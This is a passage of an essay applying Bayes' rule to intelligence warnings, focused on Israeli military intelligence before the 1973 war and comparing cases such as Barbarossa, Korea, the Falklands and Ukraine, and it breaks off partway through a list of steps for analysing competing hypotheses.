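An analyst can accept strong evidence of an event and still think the event unlikely. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) compares two reports from the same friend near Berkeley, California, one of a coyote and one of a polar bear. The blogger believes the first and assumes the second is a mistake, a lie or a hallucination. Suppose the chance of a polar bear outside her house is one in ten million, and she would falsely report one on one evening in 100,000. Her report multiplies the odds by about 100,000, but the chance of a polar bear is still only about 1%.

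The Soviet evacuation of 4 and 5 October 1973 is a good test case. Suppose Israel would see Soviet families hurriedly leaving both Egypt and Syria before half of all real attacks, and in 1% of weeks when no attack was coming. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, which would raise an analyst's probability of attack from 2% to about 50%, or from 0.1% to only about 5%.

Both analysts have multiplied their odds by 50, so they have given the evidence equal weight. One now thinks war is as likely as not, while the other can still honestly call it improbable. AMAN's use of the word "improbable" on 5 October therefore does not by itself show that it made an error. It made one only if its starting estimate was too low or it did not raise that estimate in response to the evidence.

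The three earlier exercises that Zeira cited as precedents could not justify a starting figure as low as 0.1%. If one such exercise in ten led to war, three in a row would still pass quietly 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Egypt's 23 call-ups of reservists in 1973 are better evidence. If each carried a one in ten risk of war, all 23 would pass quietly only about 9% of the time. At a risk of 2% each, they would do so 63% of the time, so even this longer run is consistent with a risk twenty times higher than 0.1%. To justify a figure of 0.1%, an analyst needed a reason to think that Egypt would not fight at all yet, and AMAN got that reason from the Concept.

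### Doubt about the Concept

A very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

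Their formula applies directly to the Concept:

**P(attack) = P(attack if the Concept holds) × P(the Concept holds) + P(attack if it does not) × P(it does not hold)**

Suppose an analyst was 90% confident at the end of September that the Concept still described Egyptian policy, and that the chance of an attack during this concentration of troops was 0.1% if the Concept held and 10% if it didn't. The overall chance of an attack is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the Concept was out of date. The table shows how far the evacuation, with its ratio of 50, should then raise the estimate at different levels of confidence in the Concept. All the figures are illustrative.

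| Confidence in the Concept | Chance of attack before the sign | Chance of attack after the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 36% |
| 50% | 5% | 73% |

A modest doubt about the Concept thus raises the final estimate from about 5% to about 36%. The sign should also lower an analyst's confidence in the Concept itself, from 90% to about 62%, and the analyst should start from that lower figure when reading the next report. An analyst who was certain of the Concept cannot make this correction, because under Bayes' rule no evidence reduces a probability of 100%.

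Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument yields a probability close to zero, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other figure is higher. They accept that in general doubt is as likely to do either. They add that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt. American intelligence was also calm, which gave AMAN a second opinion, but that opinion was not fully independent because part of the calm came from Israel.

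Confidence of 90% was probably too high by October. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick drew on the CIA's trials of the rule to warn that evidence about a government's policy loses value over time, because governments reconsider. His example was the Soviet Union's public assurance in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An analyst who found this believable in July should have given it less weight months later. AMAN's best evidence about Sadat's conditions for war dated from before he met his commanders in October 1972, and AMAN had held detailed reports of that meeting since January 1973.

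### Signs with a common cause

So far the estimate rests on one sign, but AMAN had dozens. An analyst cannot simply multiply their ratios, because most of the Egyptian signs were not independent.

Three of the signs were convoys moving to the canal, reservists reporting for duty and deliveries of ammunition. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9 before an attack, 0.9 during a large exercise and 0.05 in an ordinary week, and that the chance of a large exercise is 0.3 when no attack is coming. Each sign then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305 when no attack is coming, which makes it about 2.95 times as likely before an attack. An analyst who multiplies the three ratios gets about 26 and raises a 2% estimate of the chance of attack to 34%.

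This is far too high, because a peaceful exercise that produces one of the signs will usually produce the other two. The probability of seeing all three is about 0.73 before an attack and about 0.22 in peacetime, almost entirely because of exercises. The correct ratio is therefore 3.3, which raises the estimate from 2% to only about 6%. More signs of the same sort would add almost nothing, because together they show only that Egypt is either exercising or preparing to attack. However many arrive, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

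Once Egypt announced an exercise, an analyst had to expect convoys and reservists whether or not an attack was coming, so their ratio fell to about 1. Zlotnick thought this happened regularly near the climax of a crisis. He described a large country that threatens a small neighbour and later invades it. By the time its troops move towards the border, the analyst already expects at least heavy pressure because of the earlier threats and alerts. Troop movements are almost as likely if the country is only applying heavy pressure as if it is about to invade, so they hardly change the odds of an invasion. They seem to have been strong evidence only to someone who looks back knowing that the invasion happened.

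Zlotnick's argument is a serious defence of AMAN, but it does not cover every sign. An analyst who thinks of a harmless explanation still has to ask how probable it was beforehand. An Egyptian exercise was highly probable, since Egypt had announced it. But it could not explain why Syria's army was in full emergency deployment or why Soviet families were leaving both countries.

Suppose that such a Syrian deployment had a probability of 0.2 when no attack was coming and 0.9 before an attack, and that the evacuation had probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. If the two signs were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.45 ÷ 0.002 = 225, which would raise an estimate of 1.1% to about 71%. But a single false alarm about an Israeli strike could have frightened both Syria and the Soviet Union. If every peacetime evacuation came from a scare that also made Syria deploy, the probability of seeing both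 signs in peacetime would be 0.01 instead of 0.002. The ratio would fall to 45 and the estimate to about 33%. The Syrian deployment would then add no evidence beyond the evacuation, because an analyst who attributed the evacuation to a scare would already expect Syria to have deployed.

The Iraqi ambassador's telegram also overlapped with the evacuation, since both resulted from what Moscow had learned of Arab plans. An analyst should not multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent. But the telegram could still help an analyst choose between explanations of the evacuation. It gave the Soviets' reason for leaving, that Syria had told them of a planned attack. A quarrel between Moscow and the Arabs would have produced an evacuation, but probably not that message.

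### Using an assumption twice

An analyst who starts at 0.1% because of the Concept, and then declares the evacuation harmless for the same reason, counts the low prior twice. The estimate stays at 0.1%, when a sign with a likelihood ratio of 50 should have raised it to about 5%, and the analyst can dismiss every later sign the same way. A second, independent sign of the same strength should have raised the estimate to about 71%.

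Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, give a mathematical model of a closely related error, which they call "double updating". The world in the model is in one of two states, A or B, and people receive signals that point to A, point to B or are ambiguous. An ambiguous signal is equally common in both states, so it should not change anyone's estimate. But the people in the model interpret each ambiguous signal as it arrives, according to what they already believe, and then remember only the interpretation.

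In a worked example by Fryer and colleagues, A is true and a clear signal is right two times out of three. Two people see the same eight signals, of which three clearly point to A, one clearly points to B, three are ambiguous and one is empty. The person who began by giving A a 75% chance counts the ambiguous signals for A and ends at 99%. The person who began at 25% counts them for B and ends at 14%, though the clear signals alone would have raised that estimate to 57%. Fryer and colleagues prove that if enough of the evidence is ambiguous, a person who reads it this way may become ever more certain of the wrong answer, however much evidence arrives.

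Fryer and colleagues also tested the idea on more than 600 people, who read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty and rated each on a 16-point scale for or against. People with the most opposed starting beliefs differed by 0.8 of a standard deviation in their ratings of the same summaries. More than half the participants moved further from the average view on at least one topic. They concede that no experiment can fully rule out correct updating, because participants may have had other background beliefs that justified their readings. AMAN's analysts likewise may have had independent grounds for explaining some of the signs as harmless.

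AMAN's researchers showed a related habit when they checked the Iraqi telegram more strictly. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that people with strong opinions tend to accept confirming evidence at face value and evaluate contrary evidence critically.

People can also lose track of uncertainty that they have judged correctly. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) told 255 people about two countries testing missiles. One had succeeded in one test out of six, the other in four out of six. Another missile then exploded on the border, and nobody knew which country had fired it. The more successful country was more likely to have fired it, but one more success would change its record less, so Dewitt and colleagues counted a roughly equal rise in both countries' estimated success rates as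 the right answer. In the group that simply heard about the explosion, only 14% gave that answer. Another 12.5% raised both estimates but favoured the more successful country, which Dewitt and colleagues interpret as double updating. The largest share, 35%, raised only the more successful country's estimate, as if it had certainly fired the missile.

Other participants had to estimate the chance that each country was responsible. One group's average estimate for the stronger country was 78%, close to the correct 80%. But making an estimate did not significantly change how often people went on to make either error. The participants were paid volunteers solving a puzzle, not intelligence officers, but the result suggests how "probably part of the exercise" in one bulletin could become "part of the exercise" in the next.

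Zlotnick thought Bayes' rule guarded against some of this, because it requires the analyst to suppose each hypothesis true in turn and ask only how probable the evidence would then be, without defending an earlier opinion about whether war is coming. But he also saw that an earlier opinion could still affect how analysts judged the evidence. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba tended to doubt the refugees who claimed to have seen them. The low prior already accounts for the improbability of the refugees' story, so an analyst who also trusts them less because the story is improbable is counting the same assumption twice. An analyst can still trust a witness less for having been wrong before without making this mistake.

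Experts also find it hard to suppose a hypothesis true and reason from it. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman 2006) describes a study the two ran for Israel's foreign minister two years after the war. They asked 19 analysts, academics and officials how probable various events would be if the current peace talks succeeded or failed. The experts thought failure would make all-out war more likely, but not a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, although a war would plainly have endangered both regimes. Decades later, Lanir and Kahneman concluded that most of the experts had answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly cause each event. The experts' probabilities were also implausibly close to 50%. An intelligence service that asks its analysts for likelihood ratios may therefore get precise-looking answers to a different question.

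### When to act on an unlikely attack

Suppose mobilising costs C whether or not there is a war, and would reduce the damage by L if there is one. Mobilising is then worthwhile when the probability of war, p, satisfies **p > C ÷ L**. If C is one unit and L is twenty, the threshold is again 5%.

An analyst who was 90% confident in the Concept and saw the evacuation would put the probability of war at 36%. That analyst should recommend calling up the reserves while still thinking peace more likely than war. An analyst who was certain of the Concept would reach only 4.8%, just below the 5% threshold. Both results use a ratio of 50, which is a guess, but changing it would not much affect the first analyst's recommendation. That analyst started from a prior of 1.1%, so any evidence with a combined ratio above about 5 would take the estimate past 5%. The second analyst started from 0.1% and would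 need a ratio of about 53.

The threshold is harder to apply in practice. Reservists can stay mobilised for only a limited time, so p has to be the chance of an attack within that time. C includes the credibility a general loses if he mobilises and no attack comes, as reportedly happened to Elazar in May. Cheaper measures may also have lower thresholds. If a partial call-up cost a tenth as much as full mobilisation and averted half as much damage, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. On the illustrative figures, the risk was already slightly above that before the Soviet families began to leave, which supports the Agranat Commission's view that Elazar should have sought a partial mobilisation at the start of the week.

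Officials do not always think about probabilities in this way. The experts whom Lanir and Kahneman questioned in 1975 thought that failed talks would raise the chance of war with Syria by ten percentage points. The director-general of the Foreign Ministry replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." More than 2,300 Israeli soldiers had died in the 1973 war, so a ten-point increase in the chance of an equally deadly war amounts to some 230 more expected deaths.

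One objection to the threshold is that it might justify almost any precaution if somebody describes a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about risks from AI, replies that this objection is not really relevant where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Estimates of 5% or 36% for an attack in October 1973 are not tiny either. The paper also defends using rough and disputed probabilities, arguing that doing nothing is also a choice and needs an estimate as much as any other.

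The threshold sets how high a probability must be to justify a warning, but a warning officer must also decide whether to warn today or wait for another report. Blum and Paté-Cornell model that decision in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. Their analyst starts with probabilities for the enemy's intentions and updates them after each signal, treating sources that depend on one another as a single source. When a source reports again, she also revises the weight of its earlier reports. She then estimates when an attack might come and weighs the drawbacks of an alert now against the risk that a later one would leave too little time to respond.

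A retrospective test of the model covered the ten days before Pearl Harbor. The model began with an 85.5% chance that Japan's carriers were bound for Manila Bay and a 9.5% chance that they were bound for Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. It counted every half-day of radio silence as a signal. It recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the estimated risk to Oahu was still too small to show on the graph of the coming week.

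The result depends mainly on the losses that Blum and Paté-Cornell assigned to each outcome. They set the loss from an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu, so a very small risk was enough to trigger an alert. They found no record of how American commanders had valued either outcome, and they say they based the figures only on their own sense of history. Israel could not have used such a ratio, because each general mobilisation took most of its army out of civilian jobs. Blum and Paté-Cornell also warn that analysts can never learn from the model that their starting probabilities are wrong. If AMAN had used the model but treated the Concept as certain, its calculations would have been consistent and its estimates still too low.

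### What AMAN could reasonably discount

AMAN was right to give little weight to most of what it saw on the Egyptian side of the canal. Once Egypt had announced its exercise, the convoys, the reservists and the work on the ramps were about as likely whether or not Egypt planned to attack. The size of the final deployment was better evidence, since AMAN itself doubted that the exercise alone explained it. AMAN could also discount reports that gave only a date, because sources had named several dates since the previous autumn and all had passed without an attack. But the missed dates cast less doubt on the plan to attack than on reports of its timing, and two good sources had said in May that the attack was only postponed.

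The Syrian deployment was harder to judge. An analyst could have defended a low likelihood ratio by pointing to the September air battle, but the battle could not fully explain the deployment because the reinforcement had begun earlier.

AMAN had less excuse for ignoring the sealed orders and the unusually light radio traffic. An exercise might include either, and a ratio of 2 for the pair would be modest. But AMAN apparently left both out of its publications, which in effect gave each a ratio of 1. AMAN also lacked good grounds for treating the Concept as nearly certain nine months after it learned that Sadat had changed his policy.

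The evacuation is the clearest case of unreasonable discounting, because AMAN's analysts had said what would make it a sign that Moscow expected war. They saw those conditions met and still called an attack improbable. "Improbable" could describe both 0.1% and 5%, so they may have raised their estimate appropriately without changing the word. Zeira's phrase "low and even lower than low" is harder to reconcile with such an increase.

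Someone could still try to use numbers to defend leaving the reserves at home on 5 October. If the evacuation was only three times as probable before an attack as in an ordinary week, it raises the estimated probability of an attack from 1.1% to just over 3%, which is below a threshold of 5%. But they would then have to explain why Soviet families so rarely left Egypt and Syria in such haste at other times.

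## Other missed attacks, false alarms and successful warnings

Other governments have explained away signs of an attack under assumptions unlike the Concept. Some have also expected an attack that was not coming or believed in an arsenal that did not exist. Comparing these cases with 1973 helps separate what was peculiar to AMAN from what other intelligence services also do.

### Stalin and the German invasion of 1941

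Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. Joseph Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack in the east until he had settled his war with Britain. Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew* mentions one count of 87 separate, credible warnings that reached Stalin in 1940 and 1941. German forces also spent a year massing in eastern Europe, and German aircraft flew reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory.

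Stalin had an explanation for the German troops moving east. In two letters that Murphy found in published Russian sources, Hitler told him that the move was meant to protect them from British bombing and to hide Germany's preparations for invading Britain. The letters may not be genuine, though Steury finds them hard to dismiss. Stalin explained the warnings as disinformation or provocation. He had some reason to distrust those from Winston Churchill, since Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and would have welcomed a Soviet ally.

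AMAN's analysts often gave a sign no weight, but Stalin went further. Steury writes that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to deceive him, the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive confirmed it, so a new warning could make him more confident that no attack was coming. That amounts to giving the warning a likelihood ratio below 1, which would be correct only if people were more likely to send such warnings when Germany had no plan to attack than when it had one. Britain had at least as much reason to warn him of a real attack as to invent one.

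Fear also shaped what Stalin read. Ivan Proskurov, who headed Soviet military intelligence until July 1940, insisted on telling him the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's view, and his career prospered. AMAN's officers faced much weaker pressure, since they risked a reprimand or a stalled career for dissent.

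The count of 87 overstates how clear the picture was. Steury thinks Murphy accepts the warnings too uncritically, and notes that the German troop movements of July 1940, for instance, may have had nothing to do with an attack. Soviet agencies also disagreed about which warnings were British provocation, according to *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*. Steury still holds Stalin alone responsible for ignoring good intelligence.

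### China's entry into the Korean War in 1950

In the autumn of 1950 an American-led United Nations force drove the North Korean army back over the 38th parallel, the border between the two Koreas, and advanced towards China. Officials in Washington assumed that Moscow made the decisions for every Communist state and did not want a general war. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) traces this assumption through CIA reports from 1948 onwards. It had already led analysts to discount North Korea's preparations for its invasion of the South in June. The invasion might have made the CIA doubt the assumption, but the agency interpreted the attack as a Soviet challenge to the United States and continued to assume that Moscow was in control.

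By late August 1950, American commanders in Tokyo estimated that 246,000 regular Chinese troops were near the Korean border. Intercepted messages showed that more were coming from southern and central China. Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that they would never allow American forces to reach Chinese territory, and British and Dutch diplomats passed on similar warnings. American analysts accepted that China could intervene but doubted that it would. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told reporters that intervention would be "sheer madness". On 12 October the CIA judged intervention "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on global war. The next day China's leaders decided to fight even without Soviet military support, and according to Rose's dates their first armies were crossing into Korea.

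The analysts had understood Moscow well. On 8 October Stalin had asked Mao Zedong not to launch a large offensive against the Americans, because he feared the war that Washington thought he wanted to avoid. But the analysts wrongly thought that China would let Stalin decide, so better information about Stalin's wishes would have made them more confident in a false conclusion.

According to Grabo, it also seemed to them that China had waited too long to intervene, because an army that means to save an ally should step in before the ally has lost most of its territory. Each quiet day in October therefore reassured them. In the week before UN troops first met Chinese forces on 26 October, the American committee responsible for indications recorded an increasing probability that China had decided against open intervention.

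Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* recounts that General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, dismissed even captured Chinese soldiers as a few experts or advisers. The main Chinese offensive came a month later. Grabo says that during that month there were many hard indications of major military action, but almost no evidence of when it would come.

In *A Personal Perspective*, Patton (2002) objected that Rose's account was unbalanced and unfair to the analysts of the time. Grabo partly defends them, arguing that nobody can be sure, even in retrospect, that China was irrevocably committed when it issued its warning of 3 October, and that an analyst cannot detect a decision the enemy has not yet made. This defence is much weaker for November, when Chinese armies were already in Korea.

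### Early judgements in the British committee

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the policy departments to issue agreed assessments. Early in the Cold War, the JIC adapted an American list of 112 indicators of Soviet preparations for war, according to Goodman in *The Joint Intelligence Committee and Reading the Russian Mindset*. The JIC still misjudged Czechoslovakia in 1968.

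In June 1968 more than 25,000 troops from the Soviet Union and its allies held an exercise in Czechoslovakia, while Moscow pressed the country's leaders to abandon their reforms. The last of them left on 3 August, but many stayed just over the border, where reinforcements joined them for new exercises. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee took the new exercises for a war of nerves and thought an invasion unlikely because of the reaction it would provoke around the world. On the night of 20 August a quarter of a million troops began to cross the border.

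A Ministry of Defence study later concluded that the military evidence, taken on its own, was unusual enough to suggest more than an exercise. British analysts had moderated that reading with their judgement of Soviet politics. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee*, also by Goodman, lists three things the committee had to believe before it would conclude that a country was preparing an attack: that the country had the political will, that military action would serve its political ends, and that specific preparations had begun. Military indicators bear mainly on the third. For the first two, the committee had to rely on its view of what the other government wanted, and it almost always lacked high-level intelligence on that.

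In 1980 the government asked Douglas Nicoll, a former deputy director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, to examine how well the JIC had warned of foreign aggression. He wrote seven case studies, including the 1973 war and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, according to The Independent's *Douglas Nicoll*. His main finding was that the JIC tended to make up its mind early in a developing crisis. It then kept to its judgement, or changed it only when faced with very strong military evidence, and so missed late signs of what the enemy intended. Nicoll called this habit perseveration, and illustrated it with the difficulty of relearning a telephone number first learned wrongly.

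Two of the five other pitfalls Nicoll named explain where the early judgement often came from. In mirror-imaging, analysts assume that an adversary would act as their own country would in its place. In transferred judgement, they assume that the adversary would assess the military balance and its chances of victory as they do. The JIC's reasoning in 1968 resembled Acheson's in 1950 and the CIA's in 1973. In each case people worked out how an attack would hurt the other side and assumed that its leaders would judge the harm too great. Nicoll also warned about deception, about countries on which Britain collected little intelligence, and about forgetting that governments go to war deliberately rather than sliding into it.

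### The Falklands in 1982

Nicoll presented his report to the JIC on 4 March 1982. The minutes, listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Joint Intelligence Committee minutes*, record that the committee "was alert to the lessons to be learnt from Nicoll", but it rejected his advice to employ more staff to study possible threats. Twenty-nine days after he presented the report, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it had long claimed.

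British officials had expected Argentina to escalate in stages, beginning with diplomatic and economic pressure. The JIC had set out this view in July 1981, but added that Argentina might act swiftly and without warning if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer. In early 1982 Argentine newspapers wrote about taking the islands by force. Argentina's government grew impatient with negotiations, and in March a party of Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on the British island of South Georgia and raised their flag. Each of these events could be read as a step in the expected escalation. When the Argentine fleet put to sea at the end of the month, the public reason was a planned exercise with Uruguay.

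The Falklands invasion fits Nicoll's finding less well than the date of his report suggests. The JIC did let an old assessment stand, but the junta authorised the invasion only a few days after Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher received Nicoll's report, which left little time for decisive signs to appear. Britain also collected little intelligence on Argentine military movements. Lord Franks, who led the official inquiry, criticised the intelligence assessments but concluded that nobody could have foreseen the invasion on 2 April. *Whose fault was the Falklands war?* disputes the related claim that officials gave ministers no warning until just before the invasion.

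Afterwards the JIC created a senior post for early warning. The following year, its holder helped discover that a NATO exercise had frightened Soviet leaders.

### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear strike

The fright had been building since 1981, when the KGB, the Soviet security service, began an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, who became the Soviet leader the next year, feared that the United States was preparing to strike first. Moscow sent KGB officers in other countries lists of things to watch, such as lights burning late in government offices and activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe a strike was coming but reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

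The search became more urgent in 1983. The United States was deploying missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow in five or six minutes, and President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. In November NATO held an exercise named Able Archer. According to The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?*, Moscow saw it as cover for the countdown to nuclear war. Historians disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to expecting an immediate attack.

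Moscow feared that an exercise was preparation for an attack, the reverse of AMAN's mistake of treating attack preparations as an exercise. Soviet officers had in mind the precedent of their own army, which had used exercises to assemble the force that invaded Czechoslovakia.

Neither service's indicators could correct what its leaders believed, because those leaders also decided how much each sign should count. To judge a report of lit windows in a ministry, a reader in Moscow would have needed to know how many were lit on an ordinary night, and would have needed an officer willing to report that nothing seemed wrong. According to Gordievsky, officers sent Moscow the signs without saying what they thought of them. A list of indicators can therefore make people who expect an attack more afraid, as easily as AMAN's assumption made AMAN less afraid.

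### Iraq's missing weapons

In 2002 American and British intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The two countries invaded in March 2003, and searchers found no stockpiles. Analysts had good grounds for the assumption. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden others from United Nations inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991 the inspectors had also found its nuclear work further advanced than Western services had thought, so analysts had reason not to underestimate Iraq again.

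Lord Butler's 2004 review found that British analysts had relied too heavily on some agents' reports about Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry, a later and larger British investigation, records that three streams of reporting behind the government's published case were withdrawn after the war. One of them had supported the claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. These reports were welcome, unlike the telegram in which AMAN's researchers had spent hours looking for faults. A similar effort might have exposed the weak British reports earlier.

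The assumption that Iraq was hiding its weapons could also explain why inspectors, who returned in November 2002, did not find them. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure the weapons existed, and each of ten searches had a one-in-five chance of finding them if they did. The chance of all ten searches failing would be about 11% (0.8 to the power of ten) if the weapons existed and 100% if they did not, so ten failures should lower the analyst's confidence from 90% to about 49%. These figures are invented, and confidence should fall less if a single well-organised scheme of concealment could defeat all ten searches at once. But if the analyst treats every failure as proof of good hiding, no number of failed searches can lower their confidence.

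### Real plans that look like false alarms

A warning can also appear false because the enemy has postponed a real attack. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with set dates, in which about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. Hitler reportedly postponed his western offensive of 1940 twenty-nine times. Colonel Hans Oster, an officer in German counter-intelligence, correctly told the Dutch nearly every date and gave them a week's notice of the real one. By then the Dutch had stopped believing him and did not alert their forces, though the Belgians alerted theirs.

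These figures give a rough measure of how much a missed date should matter. The named day will pass without an attack about 44% of the time if a plan is real and every time if there is no plan, so the likelihood ratio is 0.44. An analyst who put the chance of a real plan at 50% should lower it to about 31% after one missed date, and to about 16% after a second if the two delays were independent. In the Dutch case the delays were far from independent, because one unsettled plan can produce a long run of them. Analysts therefore need to know why a date passed, and the Dutch had a source who could often have told them.

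### Ukraine in 2022

From late 2021 the American and British governments warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. Anyone could see the build-up of Russian troops near the border on commercial satellite images, but Moscow said that those in Belarus had come for an exercise. France and Germany remained unconvinced by the warnings. When Russia attacked on 24 February 2022, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv and had to make a long journey out overland.

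Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, attributes much of the disbelief to earlier American mistakes, above all over Iraq, and to Washington's surprise at the fall of Kabul a few months before. She quotes a French insider saying his colleagues considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation. So the false alarm over Iraq in 2002 made a correct warning less believable twenty years later, much as the absence of war in May 1973 had weakened Elazar's case that October.

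General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of the defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that Russia had other options. Analysts had reasoned the same way in 1950, 1968 and 1973. The French were right about the cost, whereas many of the American officials who correctly predicted the invasion had expected Kyiv to fall within days. An analyst who rated Russia's chances lower, and more accurately, could therefore have wrongly concluded that it would not invade.

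The two sides also had different evidence. American officials gave their allies detailed conclusions, but the allies had to take many of the sources on trust. Ukraine therefore shows that intelligence services can recognise a coming attack in time, but it doesn't show how much of the American and British success came from better sources and how much from a better reading of the evidence they shared with their allies.

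### The bias of studying only failures

Most of what scholars know about warning comes from surprise attacks. Ikani observes that scholars study successful warnings less, partly because governments keep them secret. Nicoll's cases also concerned acts of aggression. Selecting cases this way can by itself create a false impression.

Imagine 100 crises in which an army masses on a border. Suppose ten end in an attack, and analysts explained away the signs in nine of them. Suppose the other 90 end peacefully, and analysts explained away the signs in 81. The rate is nine-tenths in both groups, so the habit does not distinguish the failures from the rest. Analysts were right in 81 of the 90 crises where they explained away the signs, but a historian who studied only the ten attacks would see nine failures and think the habit disastrous. To judge the analysts fairly, the historian would have to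 compare them with a service that reacted more readily, and count both the extra attacks it caught and the extra false alarms it raised.

In December 1951 the JIC attempted something like a full count, reviewing its assessments of Communist intentions over the previous five years. It found that 33 had proved correct, or at least not yet incorrect, and three had proved wrong. The tally overstates the committee's accuracy, because it credits assessments that had merely not been disproved yet, and vague assessments are hard to disprove. One of the three errors was the judgement that China would stay out of Korea. Goodman's essay ends with a Foreign Office analyst who denied every year that war was coming and was wrong only twice, in 1914 and 1939. A count of right and wrong answers gives such mistakes the same weight as any other.

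Grabo writes that before the June 1967 war, American intelligence had judged that Israel was ready to launch a successful surprise attack and that Egypt was not planning to strike first. Both judgements were correct, although American intelligence did not know the date of the attack. The problem was easier than in October 1973, because both sides had mobilised during a public crisis and everybody recognised that war was possible. The case is some evidence that analysts read military signs well when they do not strongly assume peace, but weaker evidence of how well they can read them when they do.

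### Grading a warning by its parts

Ikani, a political scientist at Leiden University, wants scholars to stop sorting warnings into successes and failures. She grades three things separately. The first is the analysis, meaning whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The second is whether the warning reached the people who could act on it, and the third is how receptive those people were. Each receives one of five grades, from full success through near success, moderate success or failure, and significant failure to complete failure. She tries the scheme on three cases:

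| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the European Union | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

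In the American case, the intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic Party's computers. An FBI agent telephoned the party that September but reached a general help desk, and the party did not cooperate fully until June 2016. Better analysis would not have helped. Before the annexation of Crimea, by contrast, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their European colleagues directly, but the colleagues discounted the warnings as the views of known hawks.

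In the British case, the closest to 1973, a prevailing assumption determined what form officials expected a known danger to take. The government had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country since 2010, but its plans assumed influenza. A 2018 national assessment scored the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at only three.

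Ikani counts the American warnings about Ukraine as a full success, even though they did not stop the invasion, because Washington understood them in time to act. By the same criteria, AMAN would do badly in 1973 for analysis, and also for communication, since its officers held back the Iraqi telegram and the memoranda from Southern Command. Israel's leaders are harder to grade. Ikani writes that they did receive warning and hesitated to mobilise because they feared provoking Egypt and Syria and harming the economy. But AMAN had mostly reassured them until the last morning, and if they believed its estimates, they were receptive to bad advice.

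The scheme has a similar difficulty with false alarms. All three of Ikani's test cases are threats that materialised. Her lowest grade for analysis is for a service that gives no meaningful warning in time, and she has no separate grade for a confident warning of a threat that does not exist. The British estimates of Iraq's weapons reached ministers promptly and ministers took them seriously, so two of the three grades might look respectable.

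## Tests of techniques meant to loosen a strong assumption

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring American intelligence analysts to use "structured" techniques, which were meant to stop them settling too early on one explanation. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. Hardly anyone had tested the techniques. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), intelligence services adopted most of them because they looked sensible, and many of the people who taught them assumed that trying them could do no harm.

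### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed the best known of these techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). He wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst using ACH goes through eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working along one row at a time, rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
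4. Delete the rows that do not help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column, ignoring the positive ones, and favour the hypothesis with the least against it.
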